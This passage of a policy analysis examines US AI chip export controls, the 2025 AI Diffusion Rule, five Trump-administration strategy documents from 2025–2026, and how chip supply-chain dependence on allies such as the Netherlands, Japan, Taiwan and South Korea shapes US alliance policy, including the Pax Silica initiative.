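- **Foreign goods.** The foreign direct product rule stopped companies in other countries from selling China the restricted chips.

The limit on data exchange mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. It also left a loophole, which Nvidia used to make the A800 for the Chinese market. This chip was like the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, which put it below the limit. The government closed the loophole a year later by judging chips on their computing performance alone.

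### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

Chip factories need some machines that American companies do not make. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Tokyo Electron is one of several important Japanese suppliers. American officials had negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments for months, but the talks moved slowly, so they decided to act alone. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, called this "a down payment" that would show the allies the United States had "skin in the game".

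The talks then sped up. In January 2023, Sullivan met separately with his Dutch and Japanese counterparts at Blair House and gave them three arrows stitched together on white fabric, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. By the end of the month, both countries had agreed to follow the American lead. Their own controls took effect later that year, and neither government named China as the target.

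Neither Japan nor the Netherlands was enthusiastic. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo said Japan acted partly because it did not want China to develop AI for military use. He added that Japan was plainly following the United States, and that its government could accept the lost profits but "cannot accept conflict with the United States". On this account, Japan was moved more by fear of abandonment than by belief in an AI race. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later led the effort to make the allies' rules as strict as America's. One person familiar with the negotiations said she was "very willing to pressure them, threaten them". The three governments disagreed about which tools and Chinese companies to restrict, and whether Dutch and Japanese engineers could keep servicing machines in China.

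Legal differences account for only part of this resistance. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025) found that allies often lack an equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule, but can generally introduce some controls on advanced chips and equipment if they choose to. In December 2024, when the United States extended its export controls to more chipmaking equipment made abroad, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

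The United States therefore acted alone in October 2022 to get allies to join, because it thought it needed them. Raimondo said in 2024 that the American rules would achieve little if China could buy the same goods from Japan, South Korea or Europe. But the United States decided the policy before consulting its allies, which fell short of the coalition that the NSCAI had proposed.

### The 2024 memorandum and the growing interest in AGI

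Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued on 24 October 2024, directed the government to keep the United States in the lead in developing safe AI, use frontier models for national security, and help build international rules for the technology. Biden described the network of American allies as a major advantage over competitors. He told the Pentagon to study, with the State Department and the intelligence agencies, which allies the United States could develop and share military AI with, and told the State Department to write a strategy for promoting international norms. The memorandum thus treated selected allies as partners in building and using AI, but it mostly ordered studies and plans instead of making binding commitments.

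Others in Washington wanted to go much further. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, as MeriTalk reported. In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a successor to the NSCAI that Schmidt funded, urged the next president in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) to start several such programmes at once to "secure dominance for the next century". It also called for options to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that other countries used against the United States.

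In 2021 the NSCAI had devoted a whole chapter to a coalition of allies, but its successor gave international cooperation only a few lines in a list of defensive measures. Neither proposal was government policy, and Schmidt soon had doubts. In March 2025 he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned against a bid for dominance. That August he and Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that a fixation on AGI could leave the United States behind China in using existing AI.

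### The AI Diffusion Rule

By late 2024, American officials had begun to worry that Chinese companies could obtain restricted chips through other countries. They also worried about the huge data centres that Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted to build. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, interviewed dozens of officials, executives and analysts and found three schools of thought. Supporters of "control" wanted to keep the best AI within a small group of allies, supporters of "diffusion" wanted to sell it as widely as possible, and supporters of "leverage" wanted to trade it for concessions. Control appealed most to national security officials and analysts who expected AI to become dramatically more powerful soon. If AI is about to transform the balance of power, the government of a half-friendly country might one day seize a data centre built there,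 as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. It combined control with leverage by dividing countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national limit |
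| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, Portugal, Greece, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and India | A national limit equal to about 50,000 H100s in total for 2025–2027, with ways to get more |
| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Almost none |

The rule limited each middle-tier country to 790 million units of processing performance over three years. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 50,000 H100s. That is small for a whole country, since the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia alone may hold the equivalent of 81,000.

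A middle-tier country could roughly double its chip limit by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year did not count towards the limit. A company from a middle-tier country that met American security standards could also apply for its own, much higher limit, equal to up to 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

Companies from top-tier countries could apply for general permission to build data centres in most of the world, but had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in those countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s would have needed to keep at least 500,000 at home and could have placed no more than 70,000 in Poland. Farrell's *America's plan to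 control global AI*, published in Programmable Mutter, quotes Bloomberg's reporters, who described the goal as ensuring that the United States and its allies always had more computing power than the rest of the world. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

The tiers did not follow America's alliances. Of NATO's 32 members, 19 were in the middle tier, as were 17 of the European Union's 27 countries, even though the EU is a single market. Poland, which hosts thousands of American troops, could buy fewer chips than Ireland, which is not in NATO. The Polish government protested. Two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy American chips without limits.

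Nvidia attacked the rule as a "regulatory morass". The analyst Karl Freund, quoted in Mathis's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?*, thought China would benefit because its slower chips might become the only ones many developers could get. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Pentagon, acknowledged that the more American technology there is abroad, the more of it is likely to reach China, but that tight limits leave gaps Chinese companies could fill.

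The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Five days earlier, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, posted that the rule "MUST GO" for the United States to win the AI race. The Commerce Department also objected that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The limits never took effect, but middle-tier allies had learned that the US government was willing to restrict how many chips they could buy.

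### Military and industrial motives

The Biden administration publicly justified the October 2022 controls by citing human rights abuses and China's military modernisation, including the use of supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, rather than AGI. The timing partly supports this explanation. The Trump administration had restricted Huawei and China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, by 2020, and Transformer dates the spread of ideas about imminent AGI among US policymakers to after ChatGPT, which was released the month after the controls.

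Some people doubt that China's military was the real concern. The Cairo Review points out that the Chinese companies building the most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the armed forces. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, calls the military justification "a nice lie", because the Chinese military will use AI whether or not ordinary companies can buy a particular chip. Defenders of the controls can answer that nobody can reliably tell which Chinese buyers will pass chips to the military, so only a ban on the whole country would work. But such a ban also slows Chinese AI in general, so the design of the 2022 rule doesn't show which aim mattered more.

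Industrial policy is a weaker explanation for the export controls. Although Biden signed a law in August 2022 that provided about $52 billion for the American chip industry, and the NSCAI had recommended subsidies and controls together, a government whose main aim was to help its chip companies would be unlikely to cut them off from one of their largest markets. In 2023, Raimondo's department, which managed the subsidies, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the White House and three other agencies overruled it.

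The expectation of very powerful AI does more to explain the Diffusion Rule. Fear of smuggling could justify inspections and licences in Poland or Portugal, and Horowitz recalls that both parties saw diversion to China as the biggest risk at the time. But fear of smuggling does not explain why American companies had to keep half their computing power at home even if they wanted to build in Britain or Japan. That requirement makes sense if whoever hosts the computers will control a decisive technology. An unnamed US official told the Financial Times that American models were only six to 18 months ahead of China's, "and so every minute counts". The expectation of AGI was probably one motive among several in 2022 and a much more important one by January 2025.

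Supporters and critics of strict controls largely agree that much depends on how soon such AI arrives. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are really about advanced AI, not chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) accepts that the case for strict controls depends on whether superintelligence is near, but rejects that case because AI progress seemed to have plateaued. The advances of 2026 have made that judgement out of date and, by the same reasoning, strengthen the case for strict controls.

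## What US strategy documents and officials have said since 2025

Between July 2025 and August 2026, the Trump administration published five strategy documents setting out what it expects from AI, what it wants from allies, or both. If officials believed that winning the AI race would let the United States manage without allies, these documents would be a natural place to say so.

### The AI Action Plan, July 2025

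Expectations of AI are highest in the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. In it, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and his advisers predict an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". They also write that the United States must aggressively adopt AI in its armed forces to remain the world's leading military power.

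The advisers count allies among the winners of the race and want them to buy American AI. Under the plan, the Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies for complete packages of chips, models and applications. Government bodies such as the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, would then help arrange sales abroad. The White House hopes to turn the American lead into "an enduring global alliance" whose members build on American technology. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, contrasts this with Biden's reliance on restricting chip exports.

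The advisers also want allies to help enforce American export controls by adopting them and not "backfilling", which means selling China the goods that American companies no longer can. The United States and its close allies together have near-monopolies on many parts of chipmaking, so a control works only if all of them apply it.

If allies do backfill, the advisers recommend pressuring them with the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs. Washington had already used the rule against Huawei. Secondary tariffs are extra taxes on imports from countries that trade with a target. The plan depends on allies but gives them little say in the rules they would have to follow. It does not address their defence spending or where American troops are stationed.

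### The National Security Strategy, November 2025

AI is a prominent subject among the dozens covered in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025). One of the five core interests abroad it lists is to ensure that American technology and standards "drive the world forward", particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The strategy also includes AI among the technologies that will decide the future of military power, and it describes staying ahead economically and technologically as the surest way to prevent a large war.

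The White House announced a race for global dominance in AI, then four months later rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States and promised to work with allies to maintain balances of power. The two positions are compatible, since a country can lead in a technology without dominating the world. But officials who expected AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to plan for a lasting balance of power.

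The strategy says the United States will no longer prop up the world order "like Atlas", and dozens of wealthy allies must take primary responsibility for their own regions. It also says NATO members must keep the promise they made at The Hague in 2025 to spend 5% of GDP on defence.

The White House cites cost and fairness, complaining that allies passed the cost of their defence on to American taxpayers and sometimes pulled the United States into conflicts that hardly concerned it. The second complaint is a fear of entrapment, here held by the stronger partner.

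The 2025 National Security Strategy calls for a military able to stop aggression anywhere along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, but says the American military "cannot, and should not have to, do this alone". It calls for allies there to spend more on defense and give American forces greater access to their ports. It does not suggest that AI could replace allied forces.

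Access to American technology is one reward for burden-shifting. Countries that take on more of their region's security and align their export controls with America's may get better treatment in trade, technology sharing and defence procurement. For example, an ally that raised its defence budget and stopped selling chipmaking machines to China could hope for easier access to American technology. The further ahead that technology is, the more Washington can ask of allies in return.

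The White House also counts allies as an economic asset. By its figures, allied economies total $35 trillion and the US economy $30 trillion, together more than half of the world economy. It wants to use this combined economic power to protect America's leading position and keep allied economies from becoming subordinate to a competitor. The White House doubts that some European countries will remain strong enough to be reliable allies, but says that writing Europe off would be self-defeating.

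The 2025 National Security Strategy is warmer toward the Gulf states. It says that Trump's visits in May 2025 won their governments' support for American AI, and that the US will stop lecturing the Gulf monarchies about how they govern. A country's value as an AI customer and investor may therefore matter more to the US than whether it is a democracy or a treaty ally.

Citing Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary, the strategy says the country must never depend on "any outside power" for core components of its defence or economy. Taken literally, that would rule out relying on Taiwan for chips. But the reasons it gives are secure supplies and American industry, and it applies Hamilton's principle, now more than two centuries old, to raw materials as much as to advanced technology.

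### The Pentagon's AI memorandum, January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth sent senior military leaders a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War, Trump's new name for the Department of Defense (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and describes the contest as an "AI arms race". He expects AI to change the character of war within a decade.

For Hegseth, winning mostly means leading in adoption. He writes that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future", decided by how quickly the armed forces learn and how widely they use the technology. He lists seven projects to set the pace, each with one leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. In one, Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies look for new ways to fight with AI and against it. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help commanders with work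 ranging from planning campaigns to striking targets. A third, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models.

Hegseth also wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. A new board can waive requirements that slow the work down, unless they are set by law, and military exercises that don't seriously use AI may lose funding. AI companies must accept contracts that permit "any lawful use" of their models.

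Hegseth tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which usually means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. He believes that the United States is already ahead in military AI but, unlike some advocates of racing, he does not want to use that lead to move more cautiously.

In the memorandum's only sentence on allies, Hegseth writes that the department will draw on their "access, capabilities, investments, and insights" to support shared objectives, in line with the Action Plan. The sentence is favourable, but he attaches no project, official or deadline to it, though almost everything else in the memorandum has all three. He lists America's main advantages in AI as computing power, innovative models, entrepreneurs, capital markets and data from two decades of military operations, and does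 not include allies.

This could cause problems in a coalition. If American units change their models every few months, allied units fighting beside them will need software that still works with the new versions. Hegseth requires systems built from interchangeable parts with open interfaces, which might help, but his instructions apply only to American programme managers.

### The National Defense Strategy, January 2026

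Two weeks later, Hegseth issued the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026). Its four priorities are to defend the homeland, deter China, increase burden-sharing with allies and expand the defence industry. It mentions AI once, as an example of a new technology that could help factories produce more weapons.

The same sentence contains the only use of the word "technology". According to DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026), the Biden administration's 2022 strategy referred to technology in some form more than 70 times, and the first Trump administration's 2018 strategy more than 20 times. The comparison is rough because the older counts seem to include related words, but that can't explain a drop from more than 70 to one.

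Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at CNAS, told DefenseScoop that the strategy relies on the United States out-producing China rather than out-thinking it. She expects this to fail because China has more shipyards, factories and industrial workers. Her criticism is a fair reading of the strategy, but a less convincing description of what the Pentagon was doing, since Hegseth had ordered the whole department to put AI first two weeks earlier.

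Hegseth bases his case for burden-shifting on money, geography and the number of possible wars. He worries about what the strategy calls the simultaneity problem, in which opponents attack in different regions at once, either by coordinating or because one sees that the United States is busy with another. American forces will concentrate on the homeland and the Indo-Pacific, and allies elsewhere will take primary responsibility for their own defence, with "critical but more limited" American support.

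For decades, American planners have sized the armed forces for two conflicts. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* describes the new strategy as a change to that formula, in which Hegseth keeps both conflicts but gives the second to allies. He argues that they can afford it. The strategy's only chart compares the $26 trillion economy of NATO's non-US members with Russia's $2 trillion. He also argues that South Korea, with its conscript army and strong defence industry, can take the lead in deterring North Korea, and that Gulf states and Israel can do the same with Iran.

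AI plays no part in this reasoning. Hegseth never argues that autonomous weapons or better AI models would let the United States bring troops home. If anything, he needs allies to supply forces that he does not expect to have. The strategy states, "Ours is not a strategy of isolation", and promises arms sales, intelligence and industrial cooperation to "model allies" that spend enough.

US strategy does include acting alone in one region, the Western Hemisphere. If partners there can't or won't do their part against drug traffickers, American forces will act without them, as they did in the operation against Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. This policy has more to do with the Monroe Doctrine, the old American claim to a special role in the Americas, than with new technology.

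A briefing by EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, cites an expert at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, who warns that Hegseth relies heavily on allies without specifying what will happen if they spend too little. This omission suggests that the US government does not expect to be able to do without allies soon.

### The Science and Technology Strategy, August 2026

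The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) is the only one of the five documents that mentions AGI by name. Congress required the strategy, and Willrich (2026) reports in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* that it is the first with that title since 1995.

The document is cautious about AGI, saying that "approaching or achieving" it could bring fundamentally new opportunities and threats. It groups AI with biotechnology and quantum technology as fields whose security effects and timing remain uncertain. Unlike the dominance doctrine, it calls for US leadership in these fields as insurance against being surprised by a breakthrough elsewhere.

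Their military goals are similarly restrained. Of their three priority areas for battlefield dominance, they seek "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only a "competitive advantage" in AI and autonomy. Officials would be unlikely to set a lower target for AI than for the other two areas if they thought an AI lead could settle everything else.

They also point out that no single breakthrough could defeat America's nuclear-armed submarines, missiles and bombers at once. This is partly true of other large nuclear powers too, which is a reason to doubt that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage.

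This document discusses allies more than the Pentagon's AI memorandum does. The White House calls their scientific and technological abilities a "force multiplier", a military term for something that makes a force more effective than its size suggests. It describes "technology prosperity deals", agreements with individual countries to work together on AI, quantum technology, nuclear energy and space. Partners to these deals have promised to share information about threats to research. The document also covers submarines and other technologies that the United States is developing with Australia and Britain.

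Decode39's *Washington wants to shape the global sci-tech competition* describes allies as part of the strategy, "not an afterthought". That is a fair reading, although the White House attaches conditions to cooperation. It will speed up investment from allied countries if the investors avoid partnering with America's adversaries and accept security measures. It encourages allied governments to restrict their own companies' investments in military technology abroad, and will treat such restrictions as a sign that a country is keeping its distance from adversaries. It prefers American suppliers, and turns to trusted partners when domestic supply falls short.

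### The five documents compared

| Document | What officials expect from AI | What they want from allies | How they connect the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Global dominance, an industrial revolution and continued military supremacy | To buy American AI and adopt American export controls | Allies enlarge the American ecosystem and help to keep technology from rivals |
| National Security Strategy, November 2025 | Influence over world standards and an edge in future wars | To defend their own regions, spend 5% of GDP on defence (NATO members) and align export controls | Access to technology is one reward for allies that do more |
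| Pentagon AI memorandum, January 2026 | A faster and more lethal force in an "AI arms race" | To contribute access, capabilities, investments and insights | One favourable sentence with no tasks or deadlines |
| National Defense Strategy, January 2026 | Higher weapons production | To take primary responsibility for defence against Russia, North Korea and Iran | No connection |
| Science and Technology Strategy, August 2026 | An advantage in battle, and perhaps new opportunities and threats from AGI | To share research, invest and adopt similar security rules | Allied science multiplies American strength |

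Officials do not argue in any of the five sources that an AI lead will make allies unnecessary. When they connect AI with allies, they want something from those allies, such as markets, investment, research or the enforcement of export controls. Through Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, the United States also seeks contributions from allies. Officials justify shifting burdens to allies by citing cost, fairness and the danger of several wars at once.

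Hopes of AI dominance do not seem to lead directly to burden-shifting, since the documents that express the highest hopes for AI are not the hardest on allies. Burden-shifting appears mainly in the National Security Strategy and the National Defense Strategy, which contain much less about AI than the Action Plan or the Pentagon memorandum.

Part of this may be because technology advisers write about technology and defence planners write about alliances. But Hegseth signed both of the January documents, and he didn't use either to argue that an AI-first military would need less help from allies.

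The documents better support the narrower claim that the United States wants to set the terms on which it works with allies. Allies buy American technology, follow American export rules and earn American favours, while Washington keeps the right to punish them if they don't cooperate. The partnership is lopsided, but the pressure on allies to join it suggests that the United States does not plan to act alone.

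### The memorandum of June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, Trump promises to "secure a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". This phrase comes closer to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage than anything in the five strategies, but the memorandum does not define it, and most of the orders are about buying and using AI faster. Trump tells the military and intelligence agencies to bring in the best models from several suppliers, so that they no longer lag behind what the public can use.

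The memorandum replaces the one Biden issued in October 2024 and gives allies a smaller role. Biden had told the Pentagon to study which allies could develop and share military AI with the United States. Trump's memorandum mentions them in a single sentence. The intelligence agencies will analyse foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the State Department will write a strategy to engage allies and share the findings "as appropriate".

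In less than two years, the allies' role shrank from possibly co-developing military AI to receiving some American intelligence. This is the best evidence in the official texts that higher ambitions for AI can coincide with less interest in allies. But the comparison covers only two memoranda, and the president who issued the second was sceptical of allies long before AI became a priority.

### Official statements on shared rules

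American officials have been more openly unilateral about international rules for AI. Vice President JD Vance signalled this approach early, at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, during his first foreign trip in office. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025) but by building power plants and chip factories.

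Vance named four priorities, which the law firm Mintz lists in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). He wanted American AI to be the world's gold standard, and he wanted governments to avoid excessive regulation, keep ideological bias out of AI and make sure workers benefit. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* quotes him as saying that the United States has every component of "the full AI stack", including advanced chip design. American companies do design advanced chips, but they rely on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines to make the best ones.

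More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States was not among them (Associated Press, 2025). Vance still invited foreign partners to work with American companies. According to the Associated Press' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025), the message to other governments was that there was room for them on the "Trump train", but Washington had no problem leaving them behind.

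The Action Plan turned this attitude into policy five months later. It criticized the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and other bodies for proposing too many burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan recommended that American diplomats use their position in these bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence; it did not recommend leaving them. For export controls, it favored agreements among small groups of countries, so that the United States would not have to rely on treaty bodies alone.

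Washington's distrust of international organisations extends well beyond AI. In the National Security Strategy, the White House promises to resist the "sovereignty-sapping incursions" of the most intrusive organisations. The document covers migration and free speech at much greater length than AI regulation. The AI race has given officials another reason to avoid shared rules, but they would probably have disliked such rules anyway.

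By August 2026, the official language had become a little more open to cooperation. In the Science and Technology Strategy, the White House promises to work with like-minded partners on norms and standards for new technologies, and to participate fully in international standards bodies. The strategy also praises "cooperative mutual restraint" in some areas, because an agreement not to compete can deny rivals an advantage and save money for higher priorities. Its examples, which do not include AI, are the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on placing weapons of mass destruction in outer space. The strategy leaves room for other areas by calling for regular assessments of where restraint would serve American interests.

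Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, test this attitude. The Science Diplomat reported that at a UN arms conference in Geneva in November 2026, the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Governments there agreed to start work on international rules but left open whether these would be legally binding.

Trump had already shown a preference for rules that Washington can change alone. In the June memorandum, he ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year as AI improves. A treaty would be much harder to revise. That is a drawback for a government that expects the technology to keep changing and expects to lead in it, but it would also reassure other countries.

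### Why public strategies are imperfect evidence

Governments publish strategies partly to guide their own officials and partly to persuade voters, allies and rivals. The National Defense Strategy is clearly meant in part to persuade. CSIS counted 47 references to Trump in it and compared its tone to that of a political rally. An argument about fairness is a good way to win American voters' support for burden-shifting, whatever the planners' real reasons were. Telling allies that the United States no longer needs them would be a poor way to persuade them to accept it, so the absence of that claim from the text is weaker evidence than it first appears that planners don't believe it.

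Both the National Security Strategy and the National Defense Strategy reportedly came out late because officials disagreed about how to describe China during trade negotiations. Hegseth's assurance that the United States does not want to "dominate" China may therefore reflect those negotiations as much as his military aims.

Classified strategy documents may differ from the public ones. Since 2018, the published National Defense Strategy has been a summary of a longer classified document, though CSIS could not tell whether a classified version of the 2026 strategy exists. The public 2026 strategy never mentions Taiwan, even though the Pentagon reportedly told its planners in classified guidance in March 2025 to prepare for only one scenario, stopping China from seizing Taiwan while also defending the US homeland.

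The same could be true of AI. Hegseth's AI memorandum has a classified annex, and Trump ordered another for the June memorandum. Either might contain plans for fighting with fewer allies or for sharing more AI with them. A single public mention of AI in a defence strategy is therefore weak evidence of how much AI matters in the Pentagon's war plans.

Plans also need money and people to carry them out. CSIS points out that the National Defense Strategy contains no budget figures or troop numbers, so readers can't tell from it how far American forces in Europe or South Korea will shrink. Even firm orders can go unfulfilled. Hegseth ordered that new AI models be in use within 30 days of release, but the military reportedly planned its 2026 operations against Iran with a much older one.

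## Why competing in AI makes the United States need allies

American companies make the best AI models, but they need foreign parts to build the computers that train them. An advanced AI chip depends on suppliers in several countries, and some inputs come almost entirely from a single foreign company or country. This gives the United States a practical reason to keep those countries on its side, even if it is tired of defending them.

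### One chip from design to data centre

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which began shipping in late 2024, depend on companies in several countries. Engineers in California lead the design, using mostly American software. Nvidia has no chip factories, so TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. TSMC coats the silicon with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mostly from Japanese companies. It then prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML relies on German mirrors and lasers, and on a light source that its subsidiary builds in San Diego.

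TSMC then packages the processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron, an American company that produces most of its memory in Asia. Finally, factories in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere assemble the chips into servers.

The table gives rough shares for the main foreign inputs. The mineral figures come from CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*.

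| Input | Main foreign source | Approximate share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | 100% |
| Photoresist | Japan | 90% |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan | More than 90% in the early 2020s |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | 80% in mid-2025 |
| Gallium | China | 98% |
| Processing of rare earths | China | 90% |

Even if the United States could do most steps of chip production itself, it would still depend on other countries, because the scarcest input limits the number of finished chips. A processor is useless without memory, so if the United States could make all the processors it needed but only a fifth of the memory, it could complete only a fifth of the chips by itself.

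China, the United States' rival in AI, is also the main supplier of minerals such as gallium, which is used in power electronics and radar, and rare earths, which are used in magnets for the motors in chipmaking machines. During a trade dispute with the United States, China restricted exports of critical minerals and then relented. The United States has looked to friendly countries for alternatives. In October 2025, it agreed with Australia to support a gallium refinery there with a planned output of 100 tonnes a year, perhaps a tenth of world supply.

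Data centres also need money and electricity. American technology companies pay for most of their own construction, and CSIS puts Amazon's 2025 investment in AI infrastructure at $100 billion and Google's at $85 billion. But OpenAI's partners in Stargate, a large data-centre venture, include Japan's SoftBank and MGX, an Emirati state-owned investment firm. Washington can also put heavy pressure on the allies it needs. In 2025, in return for lower tariffs, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion, in industries that include chips and energy.

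### How long it would take to replace foreign suppliers

TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. This took four and a half years even though TSMC is the world's most experienced chipmaker and the US government awarded it $6.6 billion in grants. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona. This was a major success for American efforts to bring chipmaking home, but TSMC still had to send such wafers to Taiwan for packaging. The company expects about 30% of its capacity for its most advanced chips to be in Arizona once it has built everything it plans there.

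Other projects fill some of the gaps. Intel has started making advanced chips in Arizona with its own process, but moving a design from TSMC to Intel requires reworking it, which can take years. SK Hynix plans to open a packaging plant for high-bandwidth memory in Indiana in 2028.

Lithography would take the United States longest to replicate. ASML delivered its first prototype EUV machines in 2006, and products with chips made on EUV machines first went on sale around 2019. An American competitor could learn from ASML's example, but it would have to find or create suppliers for thousands of specialised parts.

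New chip factories in the United States make the country less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan. They do much less to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, because TSMC's Arizona plant is Taiwanese-owned and uses Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals.

These delays matter most to people who expect AGI soon. If AGI is three years away, a factory that takes more than four years to build will open after the race is over, so the United States will have to rely on its current suppliers. If the race lasts 20 years, the country has time to replace many of them. Expecting an early, decisive victory should therefore make allies more valuable to American leaders until that victory, even if those leaders expect to need nobody afterwards.

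### Pax Silica

The United States has tried to organise these suppliers through Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace". It launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025, where Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed a declaration with it. In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the signatories promise to cooperate on everything from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. They also agree to cooperate on screening investments, protecting sensitive technology and responding to unfair trade practices.

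A second version, printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, uses stronger language. It refers to "coercive dependencies" where the Australian text has "excessive dependencies", and calls for data centres and networks free from the control of "entities of concern". It also opens with praise for Trump's economic diplomacy, which the Australian text omits. Neither version names China, but the differences suggest that some partners wanted the supply chains without the anti-Chinese tone.

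Pax Silica's membership grew quickly. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026 and 35 countries that had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI. But two of the most important suppliers have looser ties to the group. Taiwan attended the first summit as a guest, and the Netherlands took part without signing.

The Netherlands is linked to Pax Silica through the European Union, which joined in June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the decision as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. Sweden and Finland had joined in the spring, Germany and Portugal signed in June, and Italy followed in July.

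European governments had been divided over Pax Silica. Agence Europe's *Pax Silica no new date for green light from EU27* reported that seven EU countries had reservations in March, and that the Commission reassured them that the agreement was not legally binding and carried no financial obligations. France, the strongest critic, described it as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*. Some governments also feared that Washington would use it to divide them. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* similarly argues that the US National Security Strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage.

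According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, the Commission joined Pax Silica on the understanding that Europe would have guaranteed access to advanced chips, and said it would ask Washington to confirm that no export restrictions would apply. The request is understandable, since Biden's Diffusion Rule would have limited chip sales to most EU countries. The Commission also kept its own rules on export controls and foreign investment outside the agreement. Pax Silica therefore gives Washington no new legal power over the sale of ASML's machines, Europe's most important contribution to the supply chain.

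The EU could join without the European Parliament's consent because the declaration is not binding. Verfassungsblog (2026) describes this as a structural problem, because governments can bring the EU into frameworks designed in Washington without the scrutiny a treaty would receive.

Pax Silica's projects are small so far. In March 2026, the State Department said it intended to provide $250 million, equal to 0.25 per cent of Amazon's AI investment in 2025, for a fund to invest in minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money the government had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for an AI system to check cargo, starting in Panama.

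The most ambitious project is a 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines. In May 2026, the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippine government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors.

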